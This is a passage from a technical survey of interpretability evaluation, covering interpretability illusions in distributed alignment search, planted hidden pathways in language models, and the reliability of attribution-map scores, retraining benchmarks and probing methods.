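Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They trained one direction in the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Both were meant to encode the position of the repeated name. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100% the average difference is zero, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit, which is the intended effect of the patch.

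| What the patch replaces | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

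Memorization doesn't explain the MLP result, because the directions were tested on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not used in training. But training could find a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so finding an effective direction this way isn't evidence of what the MLP learned.

Such directions may be common. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on the output. Some of them are likely to differ between inputs in a way that a patch can use. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries everything that passes between layers at a given position.

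Their construction may also explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, interventions on a single direction closely approximated a standard editing method, but they almost completely stopped working without the disconnected part.

### The dispute over illusions

Makelov and colleagues call these directions illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think the directions reflect how the network represents information, and they raise several objections to the evidence.

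One objection is that anyone using DAS's normal score, IIA, would have rejected the MLP direction, which scored only 4.2%, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Another is that logit difference can fall a long way without changing any answers. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still outputs that name. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly 50% still matters because several components often share a signal, and three such shifts would be enough to change the answer.

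Makelov and colleagues also found directions that did change answers, in an experiment on factual recall. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction supports only a trivial algorithm, "return the other input's answer". Testing each direction on held-out facts would be a fair way to check that objection.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part can make even a correct direction fail. In the copying network, h₃ is the correct direction, but part of it lies in the space that doesn't affect the output. They calculate that with this part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

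The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length restores the full effect, for an output of 5. However, the network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it. Removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction leaves that same direction, so the misleading direction also passes the check. The check therefore can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in this network, but the 20% figure is not a good reason to distrust it in larger networks.

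Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that labeling one direction in their small network as misleading is partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden units can make it look like the natural one. But they argue that real models have meaningful boundaries between components, and that it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components contained a pair of signals that normally cancel.

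### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS normally searches only among rotations, which are linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how much depends on that limit. They proved that if the search may use any reversible function, some function will align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of finite texts is.
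- Every layer has a different activation for every input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this works. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough function can recognize each input individually. If some activation produces each answer, the function can turn every swap into an activation that produces the predicted answer. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, but note that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function.

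Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks to map a model's activations to an algorithm's variables. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object identification task with Pythia language models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. But on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to networks that were too small.

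The functions worked on ordinary held-out sentences, but IIA was low when the test sentences used none of the names from training. New inputs can therefore expose this kind of fitting if they differ from the training inputs in the right way. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction kept its effect on new names, so the same test did not expose it.

As one Pythia model learned indirect object identification, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with linear maps followed the model's accuracy on the task fairly closely, while IIA with flexible functions stayed near 100%. But IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have computed part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

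### Harmless and harmful departures from the natural range

A swap can produce an unnatural activation even when both of its sources are natural. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

Such a departure can be harmless even when later layers use the swapped value. For instance, a later layer might respond only to the value's sign. A swap could then place the value alongside others it never normally occurs with, but the output would stay the same as long as the sign did.

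An intervention that activates a hidden pathway is misleading about how the model normally works, but it could still support a different claim, such as that changing this direction is enough to control the output. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made.

An intervention can also look safe in one context and cause an error in another. In one small network, the network normally chooses class C only when a signal from the context exceeds 1. After an intervention meant to produce class A, that threshold falls to 0.75. A researcher who tests only contexts where the signal is below 0.75 will see the expected answer every time.

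To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the departure is smaller.

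### Planting pathways with a known effect

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) by adding hidden pathways themselves. Their benchmark covers 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each planted unit measures a later layer's input along some direction u and outputs

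max(0, u·x − threshold)

Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 3 and the threshold is 3.2, the unit stays at zero on every benchmark prompt when there is no intervention, and the model's decisions don't change. An intervention that raises u·x to 4 activates the unit, which can push the model towards an answer. Liu and Chen run each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off, so they can measure exactly how much of the result came from the pathways.

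In three of the four designs, an active pathway takes individual neurons outside their natural range. In the fourth, the pathway changes 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

They trained DAS on the modified models with two tasks. One was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and the other was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The table gives the share of successful DAS swaps in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

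| Model | Gender, neurons out of range | Gender, neurons in range | Agreement, neurons out of range | Agreement, neurons in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task, 81 to 100% of the successes ran mainly through pathways that push neurons out of range. The shares were lower for verb agreement, where the models' own signal is strong, and for pathways that stay in range. Liu and Chen had made the pathways powerful and designed half of the units to push towards a particular answer or in a direction likely to help. The results show that DAS uses an easy shortcut when one exists, but they don't show how often ordinary models contain one.

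### A penalty that lowers the score

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on GPT-2 small with a penalty that grows as activations in later layers move away from those that occur naturally with the intended answer. On the gender task with out-of-range pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways fell from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. They measured this share by switching the pathways off, not by the size of the penalty, so the drop is independent evidence that the penalty works.

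The overall success rate fell too, from 94–98% to 87–89%. Anyone choosing between the two directions by IIA would have picked the one that relied on the planted pathways.

The penalty was much less effective when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions that carry the model's own signal. This *restricted DAS* should fail if the signal lies entirely in those directions. With the penalty, it still succeeded on 17–41% of examples from the same task, and 92–100% of those successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on the larger models.

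### Why closeness to natural activations is poor evidence

Checking that a patched activation lies near natural ones may not be enough to show that a success is genuine. Liu and Chen tested this check by measuring the distance from each patched activation to the nearest natural one. They then calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that the patched activation lies farther away in a success that depends on a planted pathway than in a genuine success. Guessing would give 0.5.

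On the gender task, the distance had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, so the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest this is likely because a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. On verb agreement, the distance had an AUROC of at most 0.62.

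The same distance identified pathway-dominated interventions better than chance when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions. But researchers draw their conclusions from the successful ones, and among those a short distance does not confirm the mechanism.

### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen propose a test of what happens after the intervention. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. Then they repeat the intervention while *clamping* each neuron, which means moving any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. The score is

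(margin lost through clamping) / (typical margin on ordinary prompts)

The margin is the logit difference in favor of the answer the intervention produced. If it falls from 4 to 1 after clamping and the typical margin is 3, the score is 1. An increase in the margin counts as zero. A high score means the answer depended on neurons having values they don't normally have.

When planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, the test separated false successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. This result is partly by design, since Liu and Chen built those pathways to produce exactly the kind of signal the test detects. They call these cases a sanity check.

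The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and on them the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving each layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations before clamping raised it to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. On the gender task, it was still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2 small.

The test covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways through attention heads or earlier tokens. It can also overstate reliance, because clamping may cause later layers to compensate.

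### Evidence from unmodified models

Liu and Chen found little sign of a problem when they applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1. For ordinary patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

Restricted DAS also looked sound in Pythia-6.9B. None of its 2,232 successes across three tasks was suspect when it excluded only the largest component of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. The model's signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, in which case restricted DAS can succeed without a hidden pathway.

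Qwen was the exception, with about 30% of restricted DAS successes on verb agreement suspect when one or four components were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). All the suspect cases came from interventions at the final token. Liu and Chen call them candidates for false success because confirming them would require switching off an unknown pathway, which can't be done.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence against one kind of hidden pathway. On models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80–94% of false successes that pushed neurons out of range, so it would probably have detected many such cases if they were common. But it caught at most 2.6% of false successes that kept every neuron in range, so the low rates give almost no information about how often ordinary models contain pathways that allow these.

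## Input attribution: deletion and insertion scores

Researchers also ask which parts of a model's input led to its output. An *attribution map* scores every word of a text, or every pixel of an image, by how much it contributed. If a model classifies a film review as positive, the map might give "superb" a high score and "the" a score near zero. Researchers usually test a map much as they test a circuit. They remove the parts ranked highest, or keep only those parts, and see how the output changes.

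### Removing and restoring the highest-ranked parts

The *deletion score* is the model's average confidence as the highest-ranked parts disappear. The *insertion score* is its average confidence as those parts return to an otherwise blank input. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write them for images as

deletion = average over q of p(image with the highest-ranked share q replaced)

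insertion = average over q of p(image with the lowest-ranked share q replaced)

Here p is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and q takes values such as 10%, 30% and 50%. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Some papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number. A network needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it, usually with black, an average color or a blurred version of the image.

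The versions for text, *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, usually test one set of highlighted words, such as the top 10%. In the notation of Hsia and colleagues, they are

comprehensiveness = p(text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(highlighted words alone) − p(text)

If a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.3. Hsia and colleagues reversed the original sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores.

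### When the method and the score remove words the same way

Many attribution methods also work by removing parts of the input. If the score uses the same replacement value as the method, they share an assumption that gives the method an advantage unrelated to the model.

Take a made-up model that multiplies each of three tokens' values by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is 12.

| Token | Value | Average value | Weight | Fall in output if set to zero | Fall in output if set to its average |
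|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

One attribution method sets each token to zero in turn and ranks the tokens A, C, B. Another uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a token's value changes. Here the gradient is the token's weight, so the ranking is B, C, A. The next table gives each ranking's deletion score, which is the average output after removing one, two and three tokens. A lower score is better.

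| Ranking | Score sets tokens to zero | Score sets tokens to their averages |
|---|---|---|
| By zeroing (A, C, B) | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| By gradient (B, C, A) | 4.7 | 7.3 |

The zeroing method scores higher when the score also uses zeros, and the gradient method does when the score uses averages. Both rankings are valid, because token A contributes the most output in total, while token B's departure from its usual value changes the output most.

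*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for linear models. If the score replaces deleted parts with zeros, occlusion, which removes one part at a time, gives the best possible ranking, as do several methods that are equivalent to it in a linear model. The paper also states that gradients give the best ranking if the score adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. That result seems to have its sign reversed. Such noise raises pixel values on average, so disturbing a pixel with a large positive weight would raise the output, but a good deletion score requires the output to fall. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends on weight times value when the score uses zeros and on weight alone when it adds noise.

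Huang and Chan (2026) make a similar point in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* about Value Zeroing, which zeroes each token's representation in a language model and measures the effect. They say it should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion scores that measure changes in the prediction's probability. Their own tests instead measured how often the predicted label changed, which they say may weaken this advantage. In the two models they tested, Value Zeroing ranked first and second on deletion but third and sixth on insertion.

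Even for probabilities, "upper bound" is too strong if tokens' effects overlap. Suppose either P or Q is enough to add 10 to the output, and R adds 1. Zeroing one token at a time gives P and Q an importance of 0 and R an importance of 1. Deleting R first, then P and Q, leaves outputs of 10, 10 and 0, for an average of 6.7. Deleting P and Q first leaves 11, 1 and 0, for an average of 4. The advantage of a shared replacement value is therefore guaranteed only for the first token removed, or for models in which the tokens' effects add up.

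Some scores guarantee certain attribution methods a perfect result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether a map's numbers add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on a reference input. Some methods satisfy this equation by construction.

### Whether rankings survive a change of replacement value

Picard and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, using over 2,000 images. They replaced pixels with noise, single colors, local averages and other values. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on which replacement they used. They found the same instability in a vision transformer.

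Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50, across 11 replacement values and 14,000 explanations. But Picard and colleagues don't take this as evidence of reliability, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured in the network's internal representations. Insertion starts from a blank or scrambled image, so a map can score well by quickly bringing the image closer to the training data. The steady rankings may mostly reflect how the network handles images unlike those it was trained on.

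An earlier paper had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent score, but Picard and colleagues found that its rankings also changed when they used a wider range of replacements.

Removing information also traded off against keeping images natural. A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, but this can put back the information that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow, the generative model will probably paint in more, and the classifier's evidence will still be there.

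For each classifier, Picard and colleagues instead generate an artificial image that makes all activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off than the existing replacements. But the method assumes that zero activation means "no information", the same assumption that makes zero ablation unreliable inside a network.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report a more stable result in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They trained a small network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores, then compared it with two existing methods, RISE and Integrated Gradients. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of an image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on one classifier, ConvNeXt.

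| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. This is weak evidence against Picard and colleagues' finding, because three very different methods are less likely to change rank than a dozen similar ones. Møller and colleagues had also trained Ra-NEM with noise, zeros and blur, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform with a replacement it wasn't trained on.

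### Maps trained on the insertion score

Like Zhou and Shah, Møller and colleagues defend optimizing the score directly. Ra-NEM had the highest average score across four image classifiers, 0.494, compared with 0.455 for the next best method. That mostly confirms that the training worked. The result wasn't guaranteed, though, and Ra-NEM came fifth on one classifier, VGG16.

They also ran two tests that the training did not target. Adding slight noise to the image changed Ra-NEM's maps less than any other method's, and randomizing the classifier's weights changed them almost completely. So the maps are stable and depend on the classifier. But a map could pass both tests and still highlight pixels that affect the output through a route the classifier doesn't normally use.

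Zhang and McMillan looked for such routes. They optimized a separate map for each image, using a mask that blends the original pixels with a plain color:

1. Choose how much of the image to keep, starting with a tenth.
2. Adjust the mask to make the originally predicted class as strong as possible.
3. Repeat with larger shares, always keeping what the smaller masks kept.
4. Average the five masks to get one ranking of the pixels.

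On 3,000 photographs, these maps had insertion scores of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing methods. But the optimized maps were fragmented, and their deletion scores on these photographs were the worst of all the methods tested. The pixels they ranked highest could produce the prediction from a nearly blank image, but removing those pixels from the full image weakened the prediction comparatively little.

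Another test started with an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan ran the optimization once for each class other than the one the network already predicted. The optimized image produced the requested class 94.7% of the time on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. The black image contained no evidence for any of these classes, so the mask itself must have supplied it. A mask can create a pattern by blending black with another plain color.

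### How much of the score survives

To check whether a map's score depends on the network's original reasoning, Zhang and McMillan looked at channels, groups of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of the image. For each original image, they searched the last layer of channels for the one whose removal most reduced the predicted class's probability. They set it to zero, searched again, and stopped when the probability had fallen by at least half. They then recalculated the insertion score with all those channels still at zero:

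ρ = (insertion score with the supporting channels at zero) / (ordinary insertion score)

A map that scores 0.8 normally and 0.2 without the channels that supported the original prediction has a ρ of 0.25. A ρ near 1 means that removing those channels hardly changes the map's score.

The optimized maps kept about 79% of their insertion score on VGG16 (ρ = 0.793) and 82% on ResNet50 (ρ = 0.822), while the existing methods' maps kept between 34% and 46%. On VGG16, removing the same number of random channels left every method's score almost unchanged, so the difference depends on which channels are missing. The difference also persisted at three layers and with three stopping points.

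Zhang and McMillan conclude that the optimized maps reroute the computation. This resembles the planted pathways in language models, except that nobody deliberately created the alternative route in the image model.

Some of the high ρ may have a simpler cause, which is that the optimization makes the predicted class as strong as it can, and probabilities flatten out near 1. With two classes, halving a lead of 10 logits lowers the probability only from almost 1 to 0.993, while halving a lead of 2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73. A map that gives the predicted class a very large lead could therefore lose much of its support and still keep most of its score.

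The activations are consistent with this explanation. At the last layer of channels, the optimized maps' activations were much further from the original ones than Integrated Gradients' were, but closer in direction, which suggests that they were unusually strong. Integrated Gradients had a ρ of only about 0.35, so a change of direction alone doesn't produce a high ρ. Calculating ρ from logits would help distinguish rerouting from stronger activation.

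The choice of zero as the replacement value also matters. Zhang and McMillan tried replacing the channels with their averages instead, but some ratios then exceeded 1, apparently because the averages fed feature-like signals into the network. They acknowledge that zeros can create unnatural internal states too.

### A filter on the optimization

Zhang and McMillan also propose ClipGrad, a way to prevent rerouting. It records the network's activations on the original image. During the optimization, it sets to zero any part of the gradient that would move an activation further from its recorded value. If a neuron's original activation is 3 and its current activation is 4, ClipGrad blocks a push towards 5 but allows a push towards 3. A looser version blocks only increases in neurons that were inactive on the original image.

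| Map | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, no filter | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Optimized, looser filter | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Optimized, strict filter | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |

The filter lowers ρ to the level of existing methods, and the insertion scores are still higher than theirs. The filtered version behaves better but scores lower than the unfiltered one, as DAS did with the penalty that Liu and Chen added.

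The strict filter also doubled the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on VGG16, from 0.344 to 0.688. The filter is designed to preserve that similarity, so the increase only confirms that it works as intended. The strict filter also cut the success rate in the black-image test to 0.1%, but this too is partly a result of its design. The recorded activations in that test are those of the black image, and holding the network near them makes it hard to produce any other class.

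ρ is a more independent check. Zhang and McMillan choose the supporting channels before making any map, and the filter doesn't use that choice. But a low ρ is not enough by itself. A third version of the filter, which blocks only decreases in activation, had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 and still produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

Another intervention, on a vision transformer, masked the image patches that most supported the original prediction. The share of the insertion score that remained was 0.453 without the filter and 0.397 with it. However, two existing attribution methods had shares of 0.467 and 0.462, so this test doesn't single out the unfiltered maps as the channel test does. The experiments cover only image classification.

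### Raising text scores without better explanations

The program that Hsia and colleagues used in 2023 to raise comprehensiveness could also raise sufficiency. It changed the classifier instead of the map, using a detector trained to distinguish between complete texts, highlighted words alone, and texts without the highlighted words. For a complete text, it returned the classifier's normal answer, so predictions and explanations on ordinary texts stayed the same. It returned 100% confidence in the predicted label for highlighted words alone and 0% for texts without them.

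If the classifier's confidence in the complete text is c, comprehensiveness is at most c and sufficiency is at most 1 − c, so their sum is at most 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the program raised the average sum from 0.05 to 0.88. For one explanation method, the sum reached 1.00.

### Soft scores and the number of words kept

Deleting words outright produces fragments unlike anything the model saw in training. *Soft scores* are meant to reduce this problem by treating each word's attribution as a probability. A word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text, and otherwise its vector becomes zero. Let D be the distance between the model's output distributions on the original and altered texts. The scores are

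soft sufficiency = max(0, D_blank − D_kept) / D_blank

soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D_blank

D_blank is the distance when every word's vector is zero. For D_kept, words with high attributions tend to stay, and for D_removed they tend to disappear.

Huang and Chan found that these scores tend to be higher for maps with high numbers everywhere, even if the maps identify nothing important. With such maps, the first test keeps more words and the second removes more, which tends to raise both scores. The table gives soft sufficiency for several methods on film reviews, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

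| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers did better than every established method in this comparison. Value Zeroing kept the fewest words and ranked last, although it had the best average deletion score on the same model.

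Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises all of a map's numbers to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the attribution of word i. For example, squaring attributions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which lowers the expected share from 60% to 42% without changing how the words rank. Huang and Chan calculate the scores for values of π from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

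With this correction, random numbers had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both models tested. The correction did less for soft comprehensiveness, where random numbers ranked first of nine methods on one model and second on the other for short film-review sentences. Equal retention removes one unfair advantage but doesn't show that the remaining differences measure faithfulness. The corrected scores still depend on zeroed word vectors, which Huang and Chan list as a limitation.

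Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models after the correction. But for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it combines by checking which gave the best corrected scores, so the method was partly fitted to the scores used to evaluate it. A comparison with the number of layers fixed in advance would be more informative.

### Retraining after the removal

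If the problem is that the model has never seen inputs with missing parts, one remedy is to train a model on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced a benchmark called *remove and retrain* (ROAR), which deletes the highest-ranked parts from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy is supposed to mean that the deleted parts were important. Because the new model was trained on such inputs, unfamiliarity should no longer explain the fall.

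Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one we wanted to explain. Suppose two words always occur together and either one reveals the label, but the original model uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first word highest. After ROAR deletes that word everywhere, the new model learns to use the second and its accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map looks wrong. ROAR is reliable only if the new model depends on the same information as the old one, which is often not the case when the input is redundant. Its results are better evidence of which parts of the data help predict the label than of which parts the original model uses.

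The pattern of deletions can also reveal the label. If a method deletes a period from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, a new model could learn to predict the label from which mark is missing. Retraining makes this worse because it lets the model learn the pattern.

A related approach, EVAL-X, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second one on randomly masked texts to judge the highlighted words. It was meant to detect explanations that merely encode the label, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that received the best possible scores. Like ROAR, EVAL-X handles unfamiliar inputs by using another model, so its scores also depend on what that model has learned.

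### Networks with a known answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoid both retraining and guesswork by setting a network's weights by hand. In their main task, the network must say which color covers the most pixels among several patches on a plain background. One part of the network detects each color by calculating

max(0, R + G + B − 2)

where R, G and B are 1 if the pixel's red, green and blue values match the target and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if all three match. The rest of the network adds up the matches for each color. By design, every pixel in the patches matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

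When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with known relevant objects, it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge, not those in the center. A map that correctly showed this would have looked wrong when compared with the intended answer, so designing the images alone would not have been enough to establish what a correct map should show.

With the hand-set network, Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed the test only if their replacement value was the background color, a very dark gray. They failed with black, which is the usual default and looks almost the same. For Integrated Gradients, this is partly because the method multiplies each pixel's gradients by the pixel's distance from the replacement value, so every background pixel gets exactly zero when that value is the background gray.

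Zhang and colleagues define a pixel as relevant if adding it to the background or removing it changes the output. The known answer therefore assumes that removed pixels are replaced with the background color, and a method that uses that color shares the assumption. This is reasonable for their images, but ordinary photographs have no color that represents the absence of content.

They also used the network to test the insertion and deletion scores. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colors and another that responds to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do. For each version, they ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer, and again by each score. The table gives the correlation between each score's ranking and the known-answer ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

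| Response to unfamiliar colors | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 |

When the network responded unpredictably, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one. This supports Picard and colleagues' suspicion that a steady insertion ranking can still be wrong. But even when the network ignored unfamiliar colors, the insertion ranking agreed only moderately with the correct one, so strange inputs don't fully explain its errors.

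AttributionLab adds the assumption that results from a hand-built network carry over to trained ones. Zhang and colleagues say that failing the test counts against a method that is supposed to work on any network of this type, but that passing doesn't show it will work elsewhere. They didn't test transformers or text. The main task is also unusually simple. The network counts pixels, so each pixel adds the same amount to its color's total whatever the other pixels are, which means the task doesn't test redundancy.

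## Probing: erasing a concept while changing little else

Attribution maps concern a model's input, but researchers also want to know what information its activations carry, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence's subject is plural. To find out, they train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from an activation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers before these sums.

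If a probe predicts a property accurately on new examples, the activations contain that property in a form this kind of probe can read, but the model may not use it. Suppose a model stores x in one neuron and y in another, and its output depends only on x. A probe can read y perfectly, even though removing y would not change the output.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Networks are non-linear, so they may store properties in ways that a linear probe misses. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains that a powerful probe may learn the property from its own training examples, while relying little on the model.

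### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so "dog" might have label 12 wherever it appears. The labels mean nothing, and a probe can learn them only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Their measure, here called *probe selectivity*, is

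probe selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang chose the 10-unit version because it had high selectivity, so its selectivity score of 16.6 is partly a result of that choice.

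Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion drawn from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorize.

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best way to solve a control task is therefore to memorize each word's label, so a probe can look selective just because it memorizes badly.

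A control can target whatever shortcut is likely in a given study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position as the full explanation, but no control task can show that the model uses the information a probe detects.

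### Amnesic probing

*Causal probing* tests for use by changing the property in the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes. In the version that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced, the researcher erases the property. They used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which works in a loop:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
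2. Remove the directions that the probe reads from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

One round is rarely enough. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced INLP, explains that several directions can each partly capture the same property.

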